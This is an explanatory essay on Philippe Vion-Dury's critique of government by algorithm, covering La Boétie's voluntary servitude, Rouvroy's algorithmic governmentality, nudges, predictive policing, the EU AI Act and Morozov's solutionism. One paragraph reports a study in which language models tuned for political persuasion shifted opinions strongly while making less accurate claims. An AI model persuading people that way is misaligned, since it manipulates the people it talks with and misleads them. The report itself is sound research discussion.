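# Philippe Vion-Dury on Government by Algorithm and the Politics of Silicon Valley

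## Who is Philippe Vion-Dury, and what does he say Silicon Valley wants?

Philippe Vion-Dury, born in 1990, is a French writer on technology and society. In *La nouvelle servitude volontaire* ("The New Voluntary Servitude", 2016), he writes about government by algorithm, meaning the use of computer predictions to decide how institutions treat people and to steer their behaviour. He argues that Silicon Valley companies are building such a system as a political project aimed at economic and social control. Critics working on related subjects include the Belgian legal philosopher Antoinette Rouvroy, who studies how automated profiling governs conduct, and the writer Evgeny Morozov, who argues against treating social problems as technical ones.

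FYP, a publisher in Limoges, released the book after an investigation of several years. Vion-Dury has also worked for magazines. *L'avenir sera low-tech* (Vion-Dury, Garnier and Mateus, 2019), a special issue of the French magazine *Socialter*, argues for "low-tech", a movement for simple and durable technology. He coordinated the issue for the magazine, working with Amandine Garnier and Quentin Mateus, who represented the Low-tech Lab, a community that documents such technology. Its presentation opens with the question of whether people are condemned to an ultra-high-tech, ultra-connected and ultra-polluted future, and cites scattered initiatives in France and abroad that could join in a collective movement. The emphasis had moved from resistance in the 2016 book to building something, and the complaints now included pollution, which the book's summary does not mention.

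The predictions that worry Vion-Dury are statistical. A company or public body starts with records of many people whose later conduct it already knows, such as which borrowers repaid their loans. An algorithm, a set procedure carried out by a computer, searches those records for features that tend to go with the outcome, then compares a new person with the pattern. The result is a profile, a set of data patterns used to assign a person a likely behaviour or risk. If 1,000 past borrowers shared a certain mix of income, address and spending, and 80 of them failed to repay, a new applicant with the same mix gets a risk of 8 per cent. A lender with a limit of 5 per cent turns her down. The figure is correct for the group, but the lender does not know whether she would have repaid, and nobody will find out because she never gets the loan. Shops use the same kind of inference for gentler ends.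 Eric Fourneret's *Existe-il une structure de servitude volontaire dans les technologies de l'information* (2016) describes how companies analyse what people buy and browse to tempt them into buying something else, or sell the information to other companies.

### The argument of the book

The catalogue of the French defence ministry's libraries carries an unsigned summary of the book. It is short and dense, and its argument comes apart into five claims:

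1. Algorithmic prediction is becoming general in health, policing and security, recruitment, insurance, and access to information and to finance.

2. As a result, algorithms assist people, take them in hand and assess them continuously, in most aspects of their lives.

3. This damages principles on which modern societies rest: equality, privacy, freedom of choice, creativity, diversity and the desire for emancipation.

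4. The companies of Silicon Valley are the main architects of this world, and those who run the place have a "global" political project, the economic and social control of individuals.

5. People should learn to recognise the injunctions to let themselves be assisted and guided, and should resist them while they still can.

(The French *global* can mean "comprehensive" as well as "worldwide", so the fourth claim may concern how much of life the project covers more than how many countries.)

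The third claim covers rather different things. The law protects equality and privacy, at least on paper, but no court can order a culture to be creative or diverse. Some of the harms are easy to explain. The applicant in the example above is penalized for the conduct of strangers who resemble her, which is a problem for equality even if the calculation is correct. Profiles need personal data and usually become more accurate with more of it, so privacy is under constant pressure. A service that offers people more of what they, or people like them, chose before tends to narrow what they come across. The desire for emancipation differs from the others because it is a motive. People can resent losing a right and fight to get it back, but they won't do either if they have lost the wish to be free.

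The argument depends mostly on the fourth claim, which is also the hardest to prove. The first three concern effects, which nobody has to intend. A bank might adopt risk scores to cut its losses, a competitor might copy it, and equality might suffer across the country without anyone having wanted that. To show that there is a project, a critic needs evidence of purpose, such as what the people in charge have said, what they have funded, and which design they chose when another was available. The critic also has to show that the purpose is political. Fourneret cites Solange Ghernaouti, a professor at the University of Lausanne, who holds that Google, Amazon, Facebook and Apple aim to influence their users, decide their choices and predict their actions, "in a word" to enslave them. That is as harsh as anything in the summary of Vion-Dury's book. But the motive she gives is money, and a company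 can want to control what people buy without wanting to govern them. Vion-Dury goes further and claims that the purpose is political. Whether the leaders of these companies share a doctrine such as libertarianism is a separate question.

Thierry Ménissier, who teaches political philosophy in Grenoble, discusses Vion-Dury's book in *Vivre libre, quel projet dans la société algorithmique ?* (2021). He cites it alongside Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism* (2019) as an explicit statement of the view that digital life involves voluntary servitude. Ménissier takes this idea seriously but does not regard it as settled. He argues that theorists are still working out how digital power operates and that the concept of freedom is itself changing.

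### Étienne de La Boétie and voluntary servitude

The phrase comes from Étienne de La Boétie, a sixteenth-century French writer and close friend of Montaigne. He is thought to have written his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude* very young, perhaps at sixteen or eighteen, but it was printed only in the 1570s, after his death. La Boétie wanted to know why many thousands of people obey one man. He argued that a tyrant has two eyes, two hands and one body, like the least of his subjects, and that his subjects have given him every other advantage. Fourneret sums this up by saying that obedience creates power, rather than the other way round. Subjects could therefore bring down a tyrant without defeating him in battle, simply by ceasing to serve him.

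Force explains only how servitude begins. The first people to lose their freedom usually lost it under constraint, but their children grow up knowing nothing else and do willingly what their parents did because they had to. Entertainment also helps keep people in servitude. La Boétie lists theatres, games, farces and gladiators as the bait ancient rulers used, at far less cost than an army. Self-interest is another cause. Four or five men keep the tyrant in power and profit from what others do in his name, and others profit beneath them, so the tyrant uses some of his subjects to subdue the rest. Ménissier counts two more causes in the *Discourse*, credulity and a lack of practice in criticism. The tyrant feeds credulity by tending his own reputation, and the lack of practice gets worse when people are isolated and have no common place to talk.

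Vion-Dury's argument has the same structure. People accept help from search engines and fitness trackers without being forced to, the help becomes a habit, and the companies that provide it grow powerful because people accept it. La Boétie also asks what misfortune could have made human beings, who are born to live free, lose even the desire to return to their original condition. The desire for emancipation, which looked out of place beside privacy and equality on Vion-Dury's list, is very close to the desire La Boétie describes.

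Vion-Dury's one real departure from La Boétie is that he wants people to resist while it is still possible, which implies that after some date resistance would fail. In La Boétie's theory, a ruler's power consists of his subjects' service, so withdrawing that service would work at any time, even if habit makes people unlikely to do it. A deadline makes sense only if the new power could someday do without its subjects' cooperation, and "voluntary servitude" would then no longer describe it.

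### Does the term fit digital tools?

Fourneret took up this question in June 2016, the year of Vion-Dury's book, though he does not discuss the book. He argues against critics who borrow La Boétie's phrase to claim that digital technology gives people an illusion of freedom. Serge Proulx and Mary Jane Kwok Choon, for instance, base their argument on two features of Facebook. News Feed shows each change a user makes to a profile to the user's contacts, whose reactions prompt further reactions. Beacon recorded users' purchases, including those on partner sites, so that advertisers could target ads more precisely. Proulx and Choon conclude that users serve the needs of an information capitalism that watches them.

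Fourneret checks such claims against three elements from the *Discourse*: the subjection of some people by others, habit, and entertainment. He finds the closest match in habit. People book medical appointments, watch television, deliver parcels and bank with digital tools that have become nearly impossible to do without, and each routine leaves traces that companies trade in. Entertainment also fits fairly well, since social networks offer games and a stream of flattering comments, and their owners make money from the socializing.

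Fourneret's argument is thinner on the subjection of some people by others. He grants that the tyrant is harder to recognise when no prince sits on a throne, and gives the example of radio-frequency chips, some the size of a grain of rice, which a manufacturer can put in almost any product and which can reveal the habits of the person who carries it. In that example a few people watch many, whereas La Boétie described a chain in which subjects hold one another down because each gains by it. Fourneret's article has better examples elsewhere. He writes that businesses practically have to submit to digital technology to prosper, and so they bring their customers and staff with them. On a social network, each user's presence gives their friends a reason to stay.

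Fourneret then qualifies the comparison, noting that La Boétie's political questions were different from today's and that the large technology companies are not bloodthirsty tyrants. He adds that the critics leave out the benefits of digital tools. Doctors can monitor patients with diabetes or heart failure remotely, and floor sensors can detect when an elderly person falls at home. From this he concludes that the trouble lies in how people use digital tools and never in the tools themselves. He borrows the Greek word *pharmakon*, which means both remedy and poison, from the philosopher Bernard Stiegler to explain that the same drug can heal or kill depending on how it is used.

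The warning against anachronism is sound, but the distinction between a tool and its use is weaker. Fourneret himself retells an example from the philosopher Matthew Crawford, in which children "design" a teddy bear on a computer by picking its look, colours and clothes from a menu. The software's designers have already decided every option, so a child cannot put the toy to better use by being wiser about it. If Vion-Dury is right that companies build guidance into everyday services, much of the harm would come from the design, and advice to use the services well would not address it.

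The word "voluntary" raises the question of whether a person who lacks information or alternatives can consent. Someone who takes home a product with a hidden chip, and whose behaviour the seller then profiles without her knowledge, has not consented to the profiling. Fourneret's car-sharing passenger is a harder case. She joins BlaBlaCar, a French service that matches drivers with passengers, and travels more cheaply than by train. In return she hands over a great deal of information about her way of life, which Fourneret says is then sold to other companies. He argues that she mistakes her choice for control of the situation, doesn't consider what led her to want the service, and ends up consenting to her own constraint. He reaches this conclusion too quickly. If she didn't know about the sale, she consented only to the ride. If she knew and still preferred the cheap seat, she made a bargain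 that a critic may dislike, but calling it servitude takes more argument.

Lack of alternatives is a matter of degree. Fourneret observes that nobody is obliged to use digital tools, but that they are everywhere, a handful of companies supply most of them, and protecting one's data takes technical skills many people lack. Someone who gives up a smartphone may lose a job, while someone who gives up a photo-sharing app loses only an evening's amusement.

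La Boétie, however, calls servitude voluntary even without informed consent. He applies the term to children born under a tyrant, who have no memory of freedom and see no alternative, because the tyrant's power consists of their service and would vanish without it. By that standard, the term fits a social network fairly well, since the company would have nothing to sell to advertisers without users. A single user who leaves loses her contacts while the company loses almost nothing, so refusal works only when many people refuse together, as was also true for the subjects La Boétie describes.

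It fits much of the rest of Vion-Dury's list badly. In policing, recruitment, insurance and credit, the person being scored is usually not the one using the algorithm. A police force or a bank chooses the system, and the people it scores may not know it exists. A loan applicant can refuse assessment only by going without the loan, and a resident cannot withdraw her street from a crime forecast. If anyone sustains these systems by serving them, it is the officials and managers who buy them and act on the scores. They are the closest equivalent here to the four or five men around La Boétie's tyrant.

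The difference affects how people could resist. Fourneret hopes for education that trains critical judgement and for political solutions reached through international alliances, although he doubts that the world could agree on one set of rules. Education may help the car-sharing passenger, but an applicant whom a bank has scored without her knowledge needs a political solution, since no change in her own habits would alter the score.

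## How could prediction and nudging govern people?

An institution with a forecast of what someone will do can use it to make a decision about her, as a bank does when it turns down a loan, or to change what she sees so that she decides differently. Vion-Dury objects to both uses. Among the affected fields he lists, recruitment, insurance and finance mostly involve sorting people, while access to information involves steering them.

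The guidance Vion-Dury wants people to resist resembles a nudge, though the summary of his book doesn't use the word. A nudge steers behaviour by changing how choices are presented, without forbidding options or much altering their cost. A canteen that puts fruit at eye level and cake on the bottom shelf nudges its customers, who can still have the cake at the same price. Prediction can guide such nudges. In *‘Hypernudge’*, the legal scholar Karen Yeung (2019) writes that algorithms pick out correlations nobody would otherwise notice, and that a "choice architect" uses them to channel people's attention and decisions in the direction the architect prefers. While the canteen arranges its food the same way for everybody, an online shop can arrange its products differently for each customer and rearrange them after every click.

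"Injunction" is an odd word for the summary to use for the pressure to accept guidance, because someone who receives an order knows about it and can refuse. The canteen's customers may never notice that the cake has been moved. Vion-Dury's advice to identify the injunctions and resist them works for a fitness tracker's prompts to stand up, but it is less useful against search results whose order has quietly changed.

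### Algorithmic governmentality in three stages

*Gouvernementalité algorithmique et perspectives d'émancipation* (2013), by Rouvroy and the philosopher Thomas Berns, gives a much fuller account of how data could govern people. They adapt Michel Foucault's term "governmentality", which he used for the ways in which authorities direct people's conduct. Algorithmic governmentality, as they define it, rests on the automated collection, aggregation and analysis of huge amounts of data in order to model, anticipate and affect possible behaviour in advance. They divide it into three stages, but add that in practice the stages merge and work better as a result.

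The first step is collecting data. Governments do it for security and to manage spending, companies do it for marketing and stock control, and individuals post a good deal about themselves unprompted. Computers store the data by default, often before anyone knows what it will be used for. Rouvroy and Berns say people abandon this data more than they hand it over. A record of one purchase or journey means little by itself, so people don't mind leaving it behind, and it seems too trivial to be misleading. Consent plays little part, because people can't agree to a use that doesn't exist yet.

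Software then searches the stored data for correlations. A traditional statistician began with a hypothesis and checked it against data, but data mining produces hypotheses from the data. The results therefore look objective, as if the norms had come straight from reality without human judgement. Rouvroy and Berns don't object to correlations as such, but they ask people to keep doubting them, to distinguish correlation from cause, and to remember that politics sometimes means refusing to act on a correlation. They give the example of insurance, which exists to share risks. If an insurer could price each customer's risk exactly and in real time, customers would no longer share risks.

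The contrast with older statistics is slightly overstated. A lender predicting default has to decide whether default means paying 30 days late or 90, and which records to search. These are judgements, and they affect the resulting profiles. Rouvroy and Berns accept something close to this in a footnote, writing that machines carry the expectations and world views of their designers, however autonomous they become.

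In the last stage, an institution applies the correlations to a particular person to anticipate what she will do. She usually knows the facts about herself that went into the system, such as her address or last purchase, but can't see the profile the software built from other people's records or what it implies about her. Rouvroy and Berns mention credit, insurance prices, decisions about surgery and suggestions from online shops. They expect such systems to act more and more on people's surroundings, so that disobedience becomes unlikely without anyone having to forbid it.

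### Pre-emption and the reflecting subject

Rouvroy (2016), in *Le gouvernement algorithmique ou l'art de ne pas changer le monde*, calls this kind of government's method pre-emption, which means making something that is merely possible either certain or impossible. Under the law, a driver who sees a speed limit sign can obey it, break the limit and pay a fine, or argue in court that the limit is wrong. If her car is instead built so that it cannot exceed the limit, she cannot disobey, so there is no offence to judge and no hearing at which to object. According to Rouvroy, pre-emption therefore makes norms both undetectable and beyond dispute.

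Such power also bypasses what Rouvroy and Berns call the reflecting subject, a person who can think about a demand, give reasons, and explain who she is or might become. Laws appeal to her understanding and will, and the institutions Foucault studied tried to reform her character. Rouvroy and Berns argue that algorithmic government needs to do neither. It uses fragments of data too small to mean anything to her and profiles that cover many people at once, and she never has to account for herself. They claim that power no longer works mainly through people's capacity to understand and decide, but they don't conclude that people really are bundles of data or that machines control them completely.

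They illustrate this with an air fare. A traveller looks up a flight from Brussels to Pisa that leaves in three days and finds it for 180 euros. She checks other sites, finds nothing better, and comes back half an hour later to a price of 230 euros. The airline's site has used her browsing and departure date to classify her as a "captive traveller" who needs the ticket. The sudden rise is meant to alarm her into buying at once. If she used another computer with a different internet address, she would see 180 euros again.

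Rouvroy and Berns do not name the airline or report a test, so their example illustrates the practice but doesn't show how common it was. It also goes beyond a nudge, since the price changes. It supports a narrower claim than theirs. They write that such techniques produce a purchase without the buyer having formed a desire, but this traveller wanted to go to Pisa before the site knew anything about her. The alarm affected when she bought and how much she paid. With some reflection, she could also defeat the trick once she knew about it.

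The person who stops reflecting may be the official rather than the person being assessed. In *L'algorithme n'est « pas un système de prediction mais d'intervention »* (Hourdeaux, 2015), an interview for the French news site Mediapart, Rouvroy distinguished algorithms that only raise an alert from those that recommend a decision and those that come close to making it. Her example of a recommendation was parole. An officer may free a prisoner against the algorithm's advice, but if the prisoner reoffends, everyone will know to blame the officer. Rouvroy said the recommendation gets its force from these social, legal and hierarchical conditions, not from the technology. This example is more persuasive than the air fare because it explains how a system can govern people without influencing the minds of those it assesses.

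### What a lender never finds out

Suppose 1,000 people apply for a loan and 20 of them would default. A model flags 16 of those 20 (80 per cent) and 98 of the other 980 (10 per cent). The lender refuses everyone the model flags.

| | Would default | Would repay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged and refused | 16 | 98 | 114 |
| Given a loan | 4 | 882 | 886 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 114 people the model flags, 14 per cent would default, which is seven times the rate among all applicants. The model therefore predicts default better than chance, but it wrongly flags the other 98 people, or about six in every seven.

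The lender sees only the second row. It makes 886 loans and four go bad, so its default rate is under half a per cent instead of the 2 per cent it would have been without the model. The model is a success by every figure in the lender's books. The 98 errors don't appear there because those people never got a loan. This is pre-emption in Rouvroy's sense. By refusing a loan, the lender makes default impossible and destroys the evidence of whether it was ever likely.

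Rouvroy made the same point to Hourdeaux about terrorism. Attacks are very rare, so there is little data to learn from. The police also aim to arrest people before they attempt anything, so nobody can find out what a suspect would have done. Rouvroy and Berns add that people who run such systems don't regard false positives as failures, because they are screening, which aims to miss no true case, however many innocent people it catches.

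A lender can have a sound commercial reason to think this way. If one default costs it ten times what a good loan earns, refusing the 114 people avoids 16 defaults, which saves as much as 160 good loans would earn, and gives up the earnings from only 98. The lender therefore gains from using the model even though the model is usually wrong about the people it rejects. The lender would welcome greater accuracy but doesn't need to wait for it, and meanwhile 98 people who would have repaid are refused loans.

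Rouvroy goes too far when she says that such a system has almost no errors because the algorithm absorbs them and improves. The algorithm can only learn from errors that somebody observes. The lender could find the people it wrongly refuses by approving a random tenth of those it would normally reject. With 100,000 applicants and the same rates, that would mean 1,140 extra loans and about 160 defaults, enough to show how the model performs on the people it rejects. The lender remains ignorant of these errors because it chooses not to pay for the test. A regulator could require such a test for loans, but could hardly require one for suspected terrorists.

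### Does this power need an author?

Vion-Dury blames Silicon Valley companies, whose leaders he believes have a political project, but Rouvroy describes a way of governing that could spread without one. Rouvroy writes that algorithms have no political programme and optimise the existing state of affairs, fair or not. They can therefore produce unfair results without anyone intending them. If men hold most of the well-paid jobs, a hiring algorithm trained on that record will produce profiles of high performers that favour men, which makes past prejudice look like objective data. Boston used an app called Street Bump to find potholes through residents' phones. People in poor districts had fewer smartphones, so the city repaired fewer of their potholes.

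Both accounts can be true, because Vion-Dury's is about who builds these systems and why, while Rouvroy's is about how the systems work once many institutions have adopted them. A company might develop a scoring tool hoping to reshape society, and a bank might buy it to reduce bad debts. Rouvroy and Berns also say explicitly that the systems depend on human intentions and on demand from the people who use them. Rouvroy argues that the systems give neoliberal policies powerful new tools, by letting institutions charge each person her own "real cost" where people used to share risks.

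The two accounts conflict over what would end such power. If Silicon Valley's leaders are essential to it, then breaking up their companies or changing their aims should remove much of it. On Rouvroy's account, banks, insurers and police forces would continue for their own reasons. She told Hourdeaux that power is becoming harder to locate, partly because private industry is increasingly involved, and that this unsettles every strategy of resistance. Her account fits the loan example better, since the lender's arithmetic works whatever the software's designers believed. But it can understate individual responsibility. Someone at the bank set the threshold and decided not to test the refusals, and is responsible for those decisions even if no one is responsible for the whole system.

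### How well do prediction and influence work?

Rouvroy told Hourdeaux that the validity of the predictions is not the real question, since the aim is to make some things happen and prevent others. She is right about the harm to the 98. But whether anyone can make or prevent these things is also a factual question, and accurate prediction does not guarantee control over the outcome. For example, a doctor may know which patients will go on smoking and be unable to stop any of them.

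A Facebook experiment on the day of the 2010 US congressional elections showed that influence can also work with hardly any prediction. About 60 million users saw a reminder to vote, with a button to report that they had voted and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. About 600,000 saw the reminder without the pictures, and a similar number saw nothing. In *A 61-Million-Person Experiment in Social Influence and Political Mobilization*, Bond, Fariss, Jones and colleagues (2012) checked the effect against public voting records for a sample of users. Turnout was 0.39 percentage points higher among people who saw their friends' pictures than among those who saw nothing, while the plain reminder made no measurable difference. Including friends influenced indirectly, the researchers estimated that Facebook had added about 340,000 votes.

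Very few people changed their behaviour, but the total was larger than the margin in many elections. Facebook sent the message to almost everyone, without first predicting whom it would influence. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain pointed out in 2014 that the company could instead remind only likely supporters of one party. Predicting users' political preferences would then let Facebook direct the extra votes to one side, and users who received no reminder would have no way of knowing they had missed one.

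Most nudges also have modest effects, smaller than those reported in academic journals. DellaVigna and Linos (2022), in *RCTs to Scale*, compared 26 journal trials with 126 trials by two "nudge units", teams that test such methods for government agencies in the United States. The government trials covered more than 23 million people. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what the designers wanted by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials, about six times the 1.4 points in the government trials. DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70 per cent of the gap to journals' tendency to publish trials that worked, made worse by small samples.

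Prediction can fail badly too. In *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes*, an investigation for the news site The Markup, Sankin and Mattu (2023) examined 23,631 predictions that the company Geolitica made in 2018 for the police in Plainfield, New Jersey. Each prediction named a type of crime, a place and a time. Fewer than 100, or under half a per cent, matched a later report of a crime of the predicted type. Rouvroy's argument suggests that patrols might have prevented the crimes, but Sankin and Mattu looked at predictions for places that officers had not patrolled, so deterrence cannot explain the misses. Unreported crimes might explain some of them.

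A police captain in Plainfield said his department had rarely used the software, if at all, so these forecasts probably did little harm. If officers had followed them, residents of the marked streets would have faced extra stops and questioning because of forecasts that were almost always wrong. Any offences officers found would then have entered the records as if the software had been right. Here, as in the loan example, the harm from a bad prediction depends on how far an institution acts on it.

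Conversational AI is the most serious challenge to the view that influence is weak. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg, Tappin, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 language models, and measured their opinions before and after. The most persuasive set-up moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, which is a large shift. More than a third of the effect of a conversation remained a month later. The study measured opinions rather than actions, and the participants had agreed to take part, so these figures can't be compared directly with the 1.4 points from the nudge units.

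The way the models persuaded people does not fit well with the theory of hidden, profile-based steering. Tailoring the arguments to the individual added less than one point, while additional training for persuasion raised the effect by as much as 51 per cent and better instructions to the model raised it by as much as 27 per cent. The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with facts and evidence, and so appealed to the reflecting subject that Rouvroy and Berns expected power to avoid. However, the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their statements less accurate. A platform with years of records on each user might gain more from personalisation than these researchers did, but that would need to be tested.

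Of the two arguments against prediction, the evidence better supports the one that institutions can shape people's lives by sorting them. This can happen even when forecasts are poor, because a refusal takes effect whether or not it is deserved. There is much less evidence that profiles let companies steer what individuals want, though small effects matter when one company reaches tens of millions of people in a day.

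### What the European Union has banned

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, includes bans aimed at both kinds of power. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and since August 2025 companies that break them have faced fines of up to 35 million euros or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The ban on manipulation covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies only if the technique materially distorts someone's behaviour by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, leads her to a decision she would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban protects people made vulnerable by their age, disability or social or economic situation. Ordinary nudges will rarely meet these conditions. A regulator would struggle to show that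 Facebook's reminder led any particular person to vote, and would find it even harder to show that voting harmed her.

The Act also forbids AI systems that assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits. Police may still use AI to support a human assessment that already rests on objective, verifiable facts linked to a crime. Under the European Commission's guidelines of February 2025, predictions about places also generally fall outside the ban, so software like Plainfield's could be legal in Europe.

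The Act permits scoring people's creditworthiness but classes it as high-risk, which brings duties such as documentation and human oversight. European data protection law separately restricts significant decisions based solely on automated processing, and in December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws heavily on it. This partly addresses Rouvroy's worry about recommendations that nobody dares to overrule. But the restriction covers only personal data, and Rouvroy and Berns had warned that profiling can work with anonymous data.

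Rouvroy also suggested to Hourdeaux that the burden of proof should be reversed. If a member of a minority suspected that a recruitment algorithm had rejected her unfairly, the company would have to show that its decision was objective. Rouvroy admitted that objectivity is very hard to prove. She saw this as an advantage, because companies would have to give reasons for their refusals and a human being would again be responsible for them.

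## Why does he object to technical solutions for social problems?

According to the summary of his book, Vion-Dury objects mainly because help from an algorithm comes with control, even when the help is good. His later work on low-tech shows that he does not object to all technology, and low-tech objects such as bicycles are also technical solutions.

Morozov has made the wider argument at much greater length. He criticizes what he calls solutionism, the recasting of complex social matters as defined problems with technical solutions. The summary of Vion-Dury's book mentions neither Morozov nor the term, so it gives no evidence that either man borrowed from the other.

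### What Morozov means by solutionism

Morozov was born in Belarus in 1984 and began his career among people who were optimistic about the internet. In *Socialize the Data Centres!*, an interview with the British journal *New Left Review*, Morozov (2015) recalls joining a Prague organisation that promoted blogging and social networks across the former Soviet Union. Governments there soon hired their own bloggers, stepped up surveillance and attacked websites. In his first book, *The Net Delusion* (2011), he argued that the tools Western donors celebrated could equally serve the rulers they were meant to weaken.

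*To Save Everything, Click Here* (2013) asks whether the goals of technical fixes are right. A friend of Morozov's, writing in Boston Review, explains that the book supposes every project succeeds, so that tracking devices end obesity, data stop crime, and politics loses its hypocrisy. Morozov still objects, because such fixes often turn public problems into private ones. For instance, they give shoppers information that nudges them towards a better diet when a government could regulate what goes into the food. He also thinks that people need some of the vagueness, inefficiency and hypocrisy that the fixes would remove.

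In *Critique du techno-enthousiasme*, a review of the book, Treleani (2013) says the trouble lies more in how solutionists define problems than in the solutions they offer. They reach an answer before anyone has properly asked the question. His example is a cooking app that asks people to post photos of their dishes. Nobody needed it, and Treleani says its real purpose is to collect data on eating habits and resell it. The example combines accusations of muddled thinking and bad faith, but either can be true without the other.

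The idea predates Silicon Valley's version of it. In *Le solutionnisme technologique*, a study for the French foreign policy institute Ifri, Pajot (2025) traces it partly to Alvin Weinberg, who directed the Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. In the 1960s Weinberg proposed "technological fixes" so that governments would not have to change people's habits or social norms, though he seems to have known that these fixes could create new problems. Pajot considers today's solutionism more ambitious because private companies want to use it to transform society. He writes that solutionists attribute social problems to inefficiency, while others attribute them to inequalities of power or income that call for a political response.

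### An insurer that pays people to walk

Put step by step, the case against solutionism runs like this:

1. A technical tool needs a target that it can measure.

2. Choosing the target settles a question of value on which people disagree.

3. Presenting the target as a technical matter keeps that question out of public debate.

4. Responsibility for the problem then moves from institutions to individuals.

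Health and insurance are on Vion-Dury's list. In a white paper on AI, the French insurance group La Fabrique d'Assurance (2019) listed prevention as something new that insurers could offer. For example, an insurer with 10,000 customers who each pay 100 euros a month might want them to be healthier. A phone can't measure health, but it can count steps, so the insurer would take 10 euros a month off the bill of anyone who averages 8,000 steps a day.

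A step count leaves out much of what affects health, including sleep, diet and dirty air. A swimmer's exercise goes unrecorded because the phone stays in the locker, and a wheelchair user records no steps, while a warehouse worker with a bad back easily meets the target. A bus driver who works split shifts and looks after her father misses the target every month and gets a reminder to walk more.

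Suppose 4,000 customers already walk enough and another 500 start because of the discount. The discounts cost the insurer 45,000 euros a month. If each new walker's better health saves 20 euros a month in claims, the insurer gets 10,000 of that back. To recover the other 35,000, it raises the basic price to 103.50 euros. The walkers now pay 93.50, and the remaining 5,500 customers pay 3.50 more than before.

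The insurer can truthfully report that more people walk and that claims have fallen. It has also moved money from the bus driver to 4,000 people who did not change their habits. Her bill could stay at 100 euros only if each new walker saved the insurer 90 euros a month, which is most of a premium. Whether active people should pay less for health cover is an old political dispute, and the insurer took a side when it chose a number for an app. The scheme will count as a success even if the bus company keeps its split shifts and the town leaves her road without a pavement.

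The example supports the four steps, but some are weaker than others. Technical solutions need a measurable target, but so do drink-driving laws, which set a blood alcohol limit, and welfare systems, which set an income threshold. The claim about public debate is the weakest, because a parliament could debate the discount, set it by law and publish who pays for it. The objection is therefore mainly to who chooses the target and how openly, rather than to the step counter.

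Morozov's treatment of crowdfunding suggests that he would accept some of this. He expects a documentary about the causes of global warming to raise more money on Kickstarter, where the public funds creative projects, than one about the First World War. Treleani reports that Morozov doesn't mind crowdfunding as an addition to other ways of paying for films, but objects to treating it as a replacement. Similarly, a discount for walking would be less worrying in a town that was also building pavements, although the bus driver would still pay 3.50 euros extra.

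### From a way of thinking to who owns the data

In 2013 Morozov mostly criticised ideas, including solutionism and "Internet-centrism", the habit of taking the internet as a model for how society should work. In the later *New Left Review* interview, he said that a few years earlier he would have looked for better ways to regulate Google and Facebook, but now he was asking who should own the infrastructure and the data. He had begun in 2013 to pay attention to the trade in personal data, which "smart" beds and cars were extending to every hour of the day. He had also decided that European governments would reject his proposals, however good, because the proposals conflicted with neoliberalism, the doctrine that markets and competition should organise as much of life as possible.

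In *Activement soumis*, Buxton (2016) makes a similar connection through the Californian publisher Tim O'Reilly, who wanted governments to learn from start-ups that constantly use data to adjust their approach. Buxton calls this "algorithmic regulation" a neoliberal utopia because it would fit government to the consumer without political debate.

Morozov saw three options for data. Google and Facebook could go on collecting everything. People could own their data and sell it, as the computer scientist Jaron Lanier has proposed, but Morozov feared this would make them obsessed with making money from their thoughts and emotions. He preferred to let citizens own their data but not sell it. Companies would pay a licence fee and see only some attributes of the information. The state would have to pass and enforce the law, but it wouldn't need to run the storage.

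On those terms he welcomed prediction. He said public transport would probably work better if planners knew everybody's location and could send vehicles where people needed them, and he was not against monitoring devices as such. This fits awkwardly with his 2013 book. A nearly empty train looks like waste to a planner with location data, but it may be the only way some passengers can reach a hospital. Public ownership would give citizens a right to argue about that, but it wouldn't guarantee that anyone asked them, and a publicly owned insurer could still charge the bus driver 103.50 euros.

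Vion-Dury does not seem to make the same argument. The summary of his book doesn't mention ownership of data and offers only resistance as a remedy, though a one-paragraph summary could easily omit an economic argument. Morozov had complained a year earlier about criticism that treats Silicon Valley "as if it was its own historical force". He wasn't talking about Vion-Dury, but the complaint applies to any account that considers only what the companies want.

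Morozov has kept to this view. In August 2025 he attacked the economist Cédric Durand's theory of "techno-feudalism", which holds that digital capitalism has taken a new, quasi-feudal form. Durand defended the theory in *Où le numérique nous emmène-t-il ?*.

Morozov's recent writing on AI takes a different direction, criticising socialists who treat technology as a neutral instrument that only needs better goals. In *El socialismo después de la IA* (2026), he argues that AI generates values as people use it, so socialists should approach it as a field for collective experiment. He has made this case against the social theorist Aaron Benanav, who wants boards of elected representatives and technical experts to fund companies' projects according to their social results (*A Real Political Economy of Technology*, The Ideas Letter). In his reply, *The Socialist Charcuterie Board*, Morozov says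 generative AI shows that socialism has yet to work out how to cultivate freedom and creativity as lived experience.

This strengthens the original argument about targets, because if people discover what a technology is for only by using it, even a democratic board can't choose the right target in advance. But the argument is of little help to an official who has to decide this year whether to permit the walking discount.

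### Is the target real?

Morozov's friend at Boston Review suspected that Morozov was attacking a "Silicon-Valley-of-the-mind". Morozov's 2013 book refers to the game designer Jane McGonigal more often than to Steve Jobs, and the friend thought it was really about intellectuals who write on technology. Regnauld (2026), in *La sommation technologique*, likewise warns that the technology sector is not ideologically uniform.

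Pajot answers the first charge by listing libertarian investors such as Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen, but also Bill Gates and Sam Altman, and he describes solutionism as common ground for most of the industry's elite. A list of names doesn't establish what those people believe. One of his examples is also poor. He presents Hyperloop, Elon Musk's plan for very fast trains in near-vacuum tubes, as a solution in search of a problem, but travellers do lose hours in traffic, so it looks more like a bad solution to a real problem. His example of the internet-connected refrigerator fits better, since it is supposed to help manage food stocks and devise recipes, which he says users had never asked for.

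The concept of solutionism does not depend on Silicon Valley being uniform. It describes a way of making decisions, which a critic can look for in one product at a time. The insurer in the example could be anywhere and need not have an ideology. The concept is therefore easier to defend than the claim that an industry shares a political project, but it is also less useful as evidence for that claim.

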